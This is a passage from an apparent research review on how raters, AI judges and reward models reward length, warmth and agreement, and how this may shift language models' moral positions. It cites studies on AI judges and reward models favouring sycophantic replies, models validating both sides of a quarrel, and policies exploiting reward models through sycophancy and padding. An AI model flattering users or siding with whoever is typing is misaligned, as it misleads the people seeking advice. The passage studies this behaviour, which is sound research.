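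Yann Dubois, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. It predicts the judge's choices with a logistic regression that includes a term for the difference in length, much like the regression used on Chatbot Arena. It then sets that term to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the chatbot if both answers had been equally long.

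The two methods measure a length difference in different ways. According to LMSYS, AlpacaEval divides the difference by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1. A gap of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a gap of three becomes 0.995, so once the gap is large, extra length barely changes the prediction. The correction depends on the judge's preference for length levelling off in roughly this way. It covers only length, so it doesn't remove a judge's preference for answers that agree with the judge or the user.

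### Comparing people, judges and reward models on the same answers

To test whether models share people's tastes, researchers need people and models to judge the same pairs of answers, with each pair differing in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, for example by padding it with redundant phrases. Rewriting can also change an answer in unintended ways, such as making it more fluent, so the model then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one. The team compared these two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, so that both answers would have similar side effects.

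For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers took the majority choice. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged pairs made in the same way. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. The difference in sign seems more important, because it means that, on average, people slightly preferred the less exaggerated answers while the reward model preferred the exaggerated ones.

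The average also hides large differences between features. People and reward models mostly agreed in preferring lists, and disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, so the reward models predicted people's preferences worse than chance.

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and the researchers checked 2,500 of its examples for the source of these preferences. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, the formatted answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Jargon therefore had a slight advantage in the training data, even though people didn't favour it when nothing else changed. A plausible explanation is that answers with technical terms tend to be better informed, and the reward models learned to treat the terms as a sign of quality. This would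 be proxy learning, and a reward model could learn to treat a stance as a sign of warmth in the same way. The evidence is only correlational, though, and some of the preference for jargon may have come from pretraining.

Sycophancy followed a different pattern. When prompts expressed an opinion, people chose the sycophantic reply about half the time, which amounts to no preference, though with 100 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models' overall rate was close to people's, or a little lower, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 41% of the pairs, so they often favoured sycophantic replies in different cases.

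The people in this study judged replies to opinions that the researchers had supplied, so they had nothing at stake. Someone who has just confessed to missing a friend's wedding might like a validating reply more than they did.

### Newer reward models have different biases

Developers know about the bias towards length and have tried to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers had succeeded, using four recent reward models near the top of a public ranking and an older one based on a model called DeBERTa. For each school mathematics question, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model with no length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one just as often when the correct answer was padded.

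DeBERTa preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several of the recent models preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can produce a bias against verbosity.

A reward model that penalises padding can still favour longer answers. On a broad benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent models, tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers to ordinary prompts often contain more content, so a model can give them higher scores while penalising a mathematical solution stretched to nearly three times its length.

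All five models penalised hedging. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of a correct answer, the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, though a user would want the opposite. If this carries over to moral questions, training might favour firm verdicts over tentative ones, whatever the verdict.

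Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and ignorance can't explain these errors. One of the newer models had the lowest rate and DeBERTa had the highest, but a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI still reached 58%.

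Reward models also have style preferences that probably no rater expressed. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of the writing of ten language models, and found that this correlated with the reward models' scores. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the ten. Rewarding a model for sounding like another could also teach it the other model's opinions, though the study didn't test this.

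### Length, warmth and agreement come apart

The evidence suggests that length, warmth and agreement are separate preferences, which raters and reward models don't all share. Arena voters like length much more than cheerfulness. AI judges strongly prefer agreement, a preference that people reading the same replies didn't share. Recent reward models can penalise padding and still favour replies that agree with a mistaken user, and some reward models, discussed later, score cold answers above warm ones.

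The features also seem to be separate inside reward models. Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by deleting one direction from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an answer. This reduced the length and hedging biases without much loss of accuracy. It didn't work for agreement, because the same direction also carried useful information, and the models became less likely to favour answers that agreed with users who were right.

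For the missed wedding, the choice of rater could therefore change which verdict a model is pushed towards. The cool answer, which blames the user, is also the longer one. Going by the Arena coefficients, its length would probably help it more than its tone would hurt it, so voters' style preferences might push a model slightly towards blaming the user. An AI judge that favours agreement would push towards "you weren't wrong", assuming the user hopes to hear it. A reward model that penalises both padding and hedging might score whichever verdict was stated most briefly and firmly higher. These are extrapolations from general chat, invented opinions and mathematics questions, which are not much like advice about a friendship.

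### How strong is the preference?

People's preference for style looks much weaker than in the previous section's worked example. Raters in that example chose on warmth alone, and an answer one standard deviation warmer than its rival (measured across pairs with the same verdict) would win about 80% of the time. The equivalent figure for length on Chatbot Arena is about 56%, which makes the example's preference nearly six times as strong in log odds. If the reward for warmth were a sixth as large and everything else in the example stayed the same, training at β = 0.25 would raise the share of "not wrong" answers from 0.50 to about 0.57, rather than to 0.83.

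That smaller number is not an upper limit, because the reward model can favour a feature that people are indifferent to or dislike. GRPO's rescaling of scores can also magnify a slight preference when nothing else distinguishes the answers. This is more likely on a question about a wedding than on a mathematics question, where correctness usually distinguishes them.

The effect of selection on style depends on how closely style tracks reward among different answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured this for length, with 64 candidate answers to each of 512 general prompts. The absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 across the five reward models, so length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores. A developer using one of these models would put fairly little pressure on length, and any moral position that depended on length alone would probably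 not move far. Agreement with the user may be a stronger influence, given how often a user's wrong suggestion changed the reward models' choices.

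## Do longer, warmer or more agreeable answers take different moral positions?

A preference for long or warm answers can push a model towards a moral position only if those answers already tend towards it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed how eight models answered people whom a crowd had judged to be in the wrong, and found that longer answers were more critical.

### Length and endorsement on a Reddit forum

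On the forum r/AmITheAsshole, readers reply to each post with a verdict, such as "You're the asshole" (YTA) or "Not the asshole" (NTA), and vote on each other's replies. Lamparth and colleagues used a public dataset from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which includes 2,000 posts where readers blamed the poster. The dataset covers eight models: three from Meta's Llama family, two from Mistral, GPT-4o, a Gemini model and a Claude model. For each post a model answered, it has the model's open-ended answer, an AI judge's label for whether that answer endorses the poster, and a one-word verdict from a separate query. One of the Llama models answered only 476 posts, and the analysis covers 14,375 answers in total.

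The main regression was

length = β₀ + β₁S + γ(model) + u(post) + ε.

S is 1 if the answer sides with the poster and 0 if it doesn't. γ accounts for some models writing more than others, u accounts for some posts drawing longer answers, and ε is the remaining variation. β₁ is how many characters longer or shorter an answer is when it sides with the poster, compared with the length expected from that model on that post. Lamparth and colleagues fitted the regression once with the one-word verdict as S, once with the endorsement label, and once with both together. They also fitted a simpler version that adjusts for the model but not the post.

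| | One-word verdict clears the poster | Open answer endorses the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 44.4% | 38.7% |
| Adjusting for model only | +9.3 (−5.7 to 24.2) | −73.3 (−88.0 to −58.6) |
| Adjusting for model and post | −15.0 (−30.3 to 0.3) | −124.5 (−140.0 to −108.9) |
| Both labels in one regression | +16.7 (1.0 to 32.5) | −128.7 (−144.8 to −112.6) |

The lower three rows are in characters, with 95% intervals in brackets. Answers that endorse the poster are about 125 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter after adjusting for the model and the post. Without the adjustment for the post, the gap is 73 characters.

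The two estimates differ because some posts draw long answers whatever the model concludes, perhaps because the story is complicated. The gap widens once the regression allows for this, so models must endorse the posters of those posts more often than average, and pooling all the posts hides part of the difference. The larger estimate is more relevant here because training shifts probability between answers to the same prompt. It may be a little low, because with only about seven answers per post, a random intercept (the statistical form of u) only partly removes the differences between posts.

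The difference in length between critical and endorsing answers is modest. Judging by the width of the intervals, a typical answer differs from its model's average length by about 440 characters, so the difference is between a sixth and just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Critical answers were longer on average in only six of the eight models.

Selecting for length would shift a model's moral positions only if length and position were correlated among that model's own answers to the same prompt. This dataset has only one open answer per model per post, so the regression has to compare GPT-4o's answer with Claude's, after adjusting for their usual lengths. Sampling dozens of answers from one model to each post would settle the question cheaply. If the same gap appeared there, and a developer rewarded length about as strongly as Chatbot Arena's voters do, the share of endorsing answers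 in the earlier worked example at β = 0.25 would fall from 39% to about 34%. Penalising length would raise the share instead.

### Why would the critical answers be longer?

One plausible reason is that criticizing someone requires explaining the other person's side. In an exploratory analysis, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that replies endorsing the user were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. For example, an answer that clears someone for missing a friend's wedding can stop after expressing sympathy, while one that blames them probably has to explain what the friend had paid for and when the text arrived.

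The labelling rule may also have produced some of the gap. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the judge label an open answer to a post from this forum as finding the poster at fault if it acknowledged any wrongdoing. They chose this rule to avoid exaggerating how often models endorse people. But a long answer has more room for a sentence of mild criticism, and one is enough to change the label. A long, mostly comforting reply that adds "your friend may have been hurt by the late notice" would count as finding the poster at fault.

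Lamparth and colleagues probably used the same labels, since the rates in the two papers nearly match. They also had to infer from the data which of the judge's codes meant endorsement. Having a judge rate each answer's overall lean, and not just whether it contains any criticism, could show how much of the 125 characters remains.

The choice of posts also limits the finding. Readers had blamed every poster, so a critical answer always agreed with the readers. Nobody has reported the same regression for posts where readers took the poster's side. Long answers might simply be more even-handed, and so more critical of posters whether they were right or wrong, in which case rewarding length would make a model harsher. If long answers instead judge both kinds of poster more accurately, rewarding length would make the model more discerning.

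### One-word verdicts and open answers

The verdict column of the table shows no reliable link with length. After adjusting for model and post, the interval is nearly all negative, so a small link remains possible, in the same direction as the link with endorsement but at most about a quarter of its size. When one regression includes both labels, the verdict's coefficient becomes slightly positive.

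This is less surprising given how the researchers obtained the verdicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes adding the instruction "Output only YTA or NTA" to the post and cutting the reply off after two tokens. The regression uses the length of a separate, open-ended reply, so the verdict column compares a model's verdict in one query with the length of its answer in another.

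The two labels agree in 72.1% of cases. Unrelated labels with the same overall rates would agree in 51%, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is 0.43. The published rates imply that the model cleared the poster both times in about 28% of cases and neither time in about 44%. The remaining cases split into 17% where it cleared the poster in one word but criticised them at length, and 11% where it blamed them in one word but endorsed them at length.

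Cheng and colleagues report both measures for the same eight models, and the differences between them follow no single pattern.

| Model | Clears a blamed poster in one word | Clears a blamed poster in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 65% | 38% |
| Mistral-24B | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 36% |
| Claude | 45% | 46% |
| Llama-70B | 44% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama-17B | 34% | 49% |
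| Gemini | 18% | 26% |

Llama-8B is much more lenient in one-word verdicts than in answers of several paragraphs, and Llama-17B shows the opposite pattern. The strict labelling rule would explain why some open answers look harsher than the verdicts, since a model that gives the verdict "not the asshole" may still mention a small fault. It can't explain the results for Llama-17B, which often writes an open answer with no criticism of a person it blames when it has to choose a verdict. In an open answer, a model can respond to the person's distress or practical problem without judging who is at fault.

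The evidence supports a correlation between length and endorsement, but not between length and verdicts. Rewarding longer answers might make a model's advice more critical without changing its one-word verdicts.

### What people choose when they compare advice

The Reddit data contain no raters, so we can't use them to learn which of these answers people would have picked. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined preference datasets directly. Its benchmark draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. An answer can protect a user's face by validating their feelings, hedging where clear guidance would be blunter, or accepting their framing of the problem. GPT-4o scored each answer for each feature, agreeing with the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time.

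The team scored the preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets (LMSYS, UltraFeedback and PRISM), along with 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Feature of the answer | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirect | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
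| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Preferred answers were significantly more validating and more indirect in both sets, by between one and six percentage points, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. In the earlier version of the work, Cheng and colleagues class validation and indirect language as expression, and accepting the framing as content. By that classification, raters preferred a gentler manner but showed no preference on framing, the measure closest to a moral position. The study did not score the pairs for moral endorsement, so it doesn't show whether the gentler answers also cleared more people of wrongdoing.

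The preference for indirect advice also seems to conflict with the lower scores that reward models gave to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", but the two findings may concern different things. Doubt about the answer to a mathematics problem suggests it could be wrong, whereas "you might consider calling her" is a polite way of giving an instruction. A reward model that treats the two alike could penalise a kind of tact that people like.

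Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring stance in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to find each claim a user made, judge whether it was valid, and place the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Their main measure is how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The overall margin was +10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena votes and +1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries designed to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three.

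For claims about morality or relationships, the datasets differ much more.

| Kind of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply considerably more often, even when an AI grader had judged the user's moral claim to be wrong. Annotators for Community Alignment leaned very slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because Arena voters pick whatever they personally like, while annotators on a project about values may be thinking about what a good answer should do. A model's view of the missed wedding could therefore depend on which of these groups supplied its training data. However, a person whose values differ from the AI grader's judgments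 might classify the moral claims differently.

The Arena margin of +23.4 shows that agreeable replies tend to win votes on moral questions, but not why. Voters may have wanted agreement itself, or they may have wanted warmth or length, which the agreeable replies happened to have more of. Distinguishing the two requires scoring the same pairs for both stance and style, which neither study does. Published measurements of that kind seem to be scarce for moral positions, and scarcer still for political ones. Anyone with the existing Arena votes and a grader could label each reply for position, length, warmth and hedging, then check whether the agreeable reply still wins when the styles match.

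Some related evidence from inside reward models points in the opposite direction from the Reddit result, where agreeing with the user went with shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which answers that exploited a reward model through sycophancy produced nearly the same internal patterns as answers that exploited it through padding. A policy trained to exploit one of these biases also showed more of the other, so agreement went with longer answers. Both results could be right, because padding repeats what an answer has already said, while the extra length in a critical answer may well be argument. But it is risky to assume that the correlation between agreement and length will have the same sign for different kinds of question.

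### Warm answers that still disagree

A test by Cheng and colleagues bears on whether real models ever combine warmth with criticism. They took 1,591 posts where readers had decided the poster was not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the point of view of the person who was. They then collected verdicts from 11 models on both versions. On average, the verdict was "not the asshole" for both sides in 48% of pairs, and the responses validated both sides' feelings in 60%.

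Individual models don't always clear both sides when they validate both. Gemini validated both sides in 52% of pairs but cleared both in only 15%, so in at least 37% of pairs it validated someone whom its own one-word verdict did not clear. For Claude and GPT-4o, that minimum is 29%. DeepSeek cleared both sides more often (65%) than it validated both (56%). Across all 11 models, those that validated both sides more often also tended to clear both more often, with a correlation of about 0.5. With so few models, that could be chance, and a difference between models doesn't establish a correlation among one model's answers.

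A model that tells both people in a quarrel they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is typing, not applying a lenient view of what friends owe each other. If it tells the guest in the wedding example "you weren't wrong", it may well tell the friend who writes in the next day, hurt by the cancellation, that she is right to be hurt and that the guest let her down. Rewarding warmth in personal advice might therefore strengthen a habit of taking the user's side more than it strengthens any particular moral view.

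The link may come partly from people's own writing. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied the same scoring to human answers and found validation in about 19% of replies to general requests for advice, but in only about 7% of replies to Reddit posters whom readers had blamed. The comparison is loose because the two sets of questions differ in other ways, but a model that learned from such text would have had few examples of someone being told warmly that they were wrong.

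Measurement can further blur the distinction between warmth and stance. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns of conversation, criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth towards its sycophancy score, the problem that Isley and colleagues warned about. *FIGS* illustrates this with deliberately cold replies written by a model. The replies kept all three ELEPHANT scores low, but most of them failed a separate FIGS check for whether a reply offers the validation that the situation warrants. A study that used such a score to measure stance would find a correlation with warmth partly because the score already included warmth.

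### When the position itself seems warm

Better scoring can deal with that problem, but it can't help if people find certain positions warm in themselves. "You weren't wrong" may feel kinder than "you were wrong" however carefully a writer matches the rest of the wording.

The most direct evidence is an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that varied endorsement and tone independently. The researchers picked four Reddit conflicts in which readers blamed the poster and GPT-4o did not. They kept GPT-4o's reassuring answers and had the model rewrite each one to blame the poster, using the human commenters' arguments but the original's style. They then made a second version of all eight answers in the tone of a close friend. Each of 804 participants imagined being the poster and read one of the 16 replies.

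Participants rated the endorsing replies 0.64 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.30 to 0.97). The friendlier tone had no significant effect of its own on quality, trust or willingness to use the model again. If these participants had been labelling preference data, they would have rewarded the stance much more clearly than the style. However, the tone manipulation was fairly narrow. The friendlier replies were more casual and intimate, with phrases such as "Hey there", but even the neutral ones kept GPT-4o's usual politeness, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to sympathy.

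Endorsement also raised "moral trust" by 0.61 points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* lists the items behind that score, which include whether the model "is considerate" and "has goodwill". These are close to what most people mean by warmth, so participants seem to have inferred some warmth from the endorsement. The friendly tone and the endorsement together added less moral trust than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if each partly substitutes for the other. The evidence for this interaction is weak because its interval only just excludes zero.

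Psychologists had found something similar in how people judge each other. Much of this research uses sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) found that people trust someone more if they refuse to sacrifice the one. Everett and colleagues suggest that intuitions against such sacrifices are common partly because they make a person more likely to be chosen as a partner for cooperation. In a press release on Newswise, Pizarro says that people want partners who will respect them even when the arithmetic favours doing otherwise.

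In *Judging those who judge* (Rom, Weiss and Conway, 2017), participants inferred how much emotion and reasoning had each shaped another person's answer to a dilemma, and drew conclusions about that person's character. People who refused to cause the harm came across as warmer, while those who accepted it to save more lives came across as more competent. So rewards for sounding warm and for sounding capable could push a model towards opposite answers to the footbridge dilemma.

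In seven studies, Rom and Conway, in *The strategic moral self*, found that participants correctly predicted how their answers to moral dilemmas would affect others' ratings of their warmth and competence. Participants also shifted their public answers, but not their private ones, towards whichever trait the situation favoured. Most of the text that models learn from is public, so it may contain some link between sounding warm and refusing to sacrifice anyone before any rater compares two answers.

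At least one replication of the main trust finding, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, was successful, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. But as its title indicates, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) disputes that deontologists' advantage in trust is general. Everett and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, also point out that the earlier work tested only one part of consequentialism, the willingness to harm one person for the sake of others. The theory also asks people to give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's, and a preference for people who refuse to do that kind of harm doesn't settle how people react to this impartiality.

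It's also unclear how far this applies to the wedding. A sacrificial dilemma has no user whose side the speaker could take, and the participants judge the speaker as outsiders. If people trust those who honour their commitments to others, an outsider might think better of an adviser who says the promise to the friend should have counted for more, but the person who missed the wedding would probably find that adviser cold. Raters who write their own prompts could then disagree with raters who read other people's about which answer is warmer, even though both groups read the same answers.

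If a position itself carries warmth, separating style from stance depends partly on how each is defined. Let w be the warmth of an answer's wording, a its stance (1 for "not wrong" and 0 for "wrong"), and k the extra warmth that people read into being cleared. The rater then perceives a warmth of w + ka. A rater who chooses purely on perceived warmth will favour "not wrong" over a "wrong" with equally warm wording, because it seems warmer by k. Adding more pairs with matched wording to the preference data won't remove this preference, because it comes from the rater's choices. To make the two answers seem equally warm, a writer would have to word the critical one more sympathetically than the lenient one.

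A researcher could distinguish such a rater from someone who thinks the guest did nothing wrong by asking raters for their own verdict before showing them the replies. If raters who blame the guest still choose the lenient reply and describe it as kinder, they are responding to warmth. If raters mostly choose the reply that matches their own verdict, they are responding to its position, and the model is learning their moral views.

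## Which moral positions do reward models favour when style is held equal, and why?

A reward model that scores "you weren't wrong" above an equally warm "you were wrong" favours the position, whatever its style preferences. Researchers can look for such preferences by comparing answers that take different positions in the same style. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for religion, authority, national pride and other subjects on which people around the world disagree.

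### Crossing position with style

The researchers took the positions from the World Values Survey, a study of people's beliefs in about 100 countries. Answers to ten of its questions place a person on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to quality of life. The researchers added 14 more survey questions and matched each of the 24 to a prompt that someone had typed to a chatbot, such as "Do you consider family important?"

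For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two answers that implied opposite positions without mentioning the survey. A language model then rewrote the answers to be long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. This gave 16 style variants per prompt and 384 answers in all. The long versions averaged 218 words and the short ones 49.

Both positions appear in every style, so a reward model that scored only style would favour each position about half the time. If it favours one more often, the cause must be the position itself or another difference between the answers.

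The researchers tested four chat models as judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two trained reward models from the developer Skywork.

### A lean towards secular answers

When the models had no information about the user, they tended to favour answers that gave God little importance, expressed little national pride, supported less respect for authority and put quality of life above security. Their average choices fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. About 29% of the survey's respondents are in that quarter, while the largest group, 41%, holds traditional and survival values.

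The models lean more clearly towards secular values than towards self-expression values. They also moderately preferred answers that expressed low life satisfaction and little interest in political participation, both of which count towards the survival end of the scale. Ghate and colleagues describe the models as fairly liberal on abortion and homosexuality, but these were among the subjects on which the six models differed most.

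Most of the models also favoured long, cold and difficult answers, though Gemini preferred short ones. The preference for confidence was clearest in GPT-4.1-Mini. In the wedding example, rewarding coldness would make the policy harsher if its colder answers tend to blame the guest.

The secular result may not reflect a moral preference. The map position rests on ten survey questions with one prompt each, and the two answers weren't always true opposites. On abortion, for example, the answer that Ghate and colleagues labelled as less aligned with a value might be more neutral, so a reward model that scored balanced answers higher would appear to have a view on abortion.

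GPT-4o wrote the answers and may argue one side better than the other. Human checkers judged 98.6% of the samples they reviewed valid, but differences in quality too small for them to object to could still influence a reward model. The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 picked the intended answer every time after reading the relevant value or style preference. This filter selects for positions that GPT-4.1 can easily identify, and real answers are often less clear.

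Finally, two answers that both count as warm may not be equally warm. Models were about three percentage points worse at predicting a user's choice when the answers varied in warmth than when they varied in other styles. Ghate and colleagues suggest that warmth in an answer about values can confuse the models. That would make sense if some positions seem warm in themselves, as suggested in the previous section.

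### When a user's values and tastes conflict

In a separate test, the models read a profile of a user and predicted which of two answers that user would prefer. One answer took the position the user would share but in a style the user disliked, while the other took a less suitable position in a style the user liked. The instructions didn't say whether position or style mattered more.

All six models chose the style match more often. The average gap was 32.8 percentage points, or roughly two choices to one, and the largest was 46.6 points, for one of the Skywork models. The models still favoured style when the researchers repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value. The researchers ran this second test because style may have been easier to find in the original profiles, which each contained about 200 statements about values and only four about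 style.

This test measures which part of a description a model follows when it predicts somebody else's choice, so the result is not evidence that reward models respond more to style than to moral positions in general. Ordinary preference training usually supplies no such description. What matters there is how much a model's own score changes when only the position changes, compared with when only the style changes. Regressing the scores for the same 384 answers on position and style could estimate this, as in the linear reliance measure described earlier.

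### Adjusting for length

When a test doesn't match answers for style, researchers can sometimes adjust for it afterwards. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, did this for length. They tested 27 models, five of them in detail, partly on a benchmark called ETHICS. Its utilitarianism items each contain two short scenarios, one of which counts as correct. For these items, the researchers fitted

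log odds that the correct scenario wins = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in length)

and used β₀ to estimate how accurate a model would be if both scenarios were equally long.

Longer scenarios won more often with all five models. According to the fitted coefficients, a scenario five tokens longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 58% of the time with the least length-sensitive model and 66% with the most sensitive one. Accuracy at equal length was still within 0.03 of raw accuracy for every model. The two kinds of scenario averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, so a preference for length helped the incorrect scenario about as often as the correct one.

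Despite their name, these items are weak evidence of whether reward models are utilitarian. The correct scenario is the more pleasant one for the person in it, and a model can prefer that scenario without favouring harming one person to save five. The low scores also came largely from the prompt. The researchers had asked whether a situation was pleasant, then scored the situation itself as the reply. Accuracy on the standard items ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 0.69 and 0.79.

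Reward models did better on Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories about social norms. The five models scored the norm-following version above the norm-breaking one in 88% to 95% of pairs, although the prompt never stated the norm. In one pair, a man who can't find his toothbrush either buys a new one and a colleague compliments his teeth, or uses his partner's and his partner leaves him. A model could choose correctly just by preferring happy endings, so the score may partly reflect a preference about tone.

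### Why matching the style isn't enough

Even if a reward model favours secular answers in every style, style could be the reason. Proxy learning may have given the position extra weight during training, and the reward model keeps this weight when it compares answers in matching styles. A test like EVALUESTEER would have recorded the 0.2 bonus in the earlier warmth example as a preference for the position.

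Something similar could explain the secular lean. Most of the models favoured cold, difficult prose. If secular answers in their training data tended to be more formal, and the models could measure formality only roughly, they might have learned to treat secular content as a sign of formality. The developers of the chat models haven't published the data needed to check this, but Skywork's preference dataset is public, so a researcher could look there for a correlation between secular content and formality.

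Finding no preference would be more informative about proxy learning. If a reward model scores both positions equally when style is held equal, it probably hasn't learned a stance bonus, unless that bonus cancels an opposite lean from another source. Even without a stance bonus, selection could still change the policy's positions.

### Values from the base model

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it may already have values that did not come from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by having each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Single-token answers leave little room for differences in length, formatting or hedging, so this method also keeps style nearly equal.

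The researchers used psychologists' lists of words about agency (individual goals, such as success and freedom) and communion (relationships, such as love and friendship) to compare ten highly ranked reward models on 54 versions of the question. When the question asked for something good, models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. But the Llama models also favoured communion words over agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3 among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

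Those ten models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. With another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

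The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to these words. They also compared the chat versions by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy given earlier:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Read this way, the formula gives the reward that would turn one model into another. The raw log ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model is likely to use, so Christian and colleagues calculated ½(p + q)(log q − log p), where p and q are a token's probabilities under the first and second models. This gives little weight to improbable tokens. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest for the change from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama chat models that they tested.

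Proxy learning is an unlikely explanation for this gap, because the gap was present at the start of training and then shrank. Proxy learning depends on preference data, so a gap it caused should start near zero and grow.

The base model could still influence how much proxy learning takes place, because a model that detects warmth more accurately would learn a smaller stance bonus from the same comparisons. One-word answers don't remove warmth completely, since "love" is a warmer word than "success", and psychologists treat communion and warmth as closely related. Ranking single words is also very different from judging a person's conduct. A reward model that favours communion might side with the friend who paid for a wedding place, or it might favour comforting the guest.

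Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar influence on stereotypes. Reward models that scored higher on a standard benchmark were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, mostly because some families of base model did better on both. Within a family, the link disappeared.

Reward models that share a base model and learn from similar data can still have different preferences. Two of the models Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B, both start from Llama 3.1 and learned from closely related data. In sentences about people at work that differed only in the pronoun, Skywork-8B preferred the male version to the female one about 73% of the time and INF-ORM-70B about 53%. The models differ in size and training method, and chance in training may also have contributed. The prompt also affected the figures, which changed to about 61% and 47% when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added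 an instruction to complete the sentence.

### Do reward models share their raters' opinions?

Raters may also prefer a position for its own sake. The best evidence so far is the experiment described earlier, in which people gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their conduct. That result concerns taking the user's side, so we can't infer from it whether raters reward secular answers or lenient views of what friends owe each other.

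In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of the American public. Seven reward models scored the possible answers to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for that question. Elle then measured how far these percentages were from the answers given by each of 60 demographic groups.

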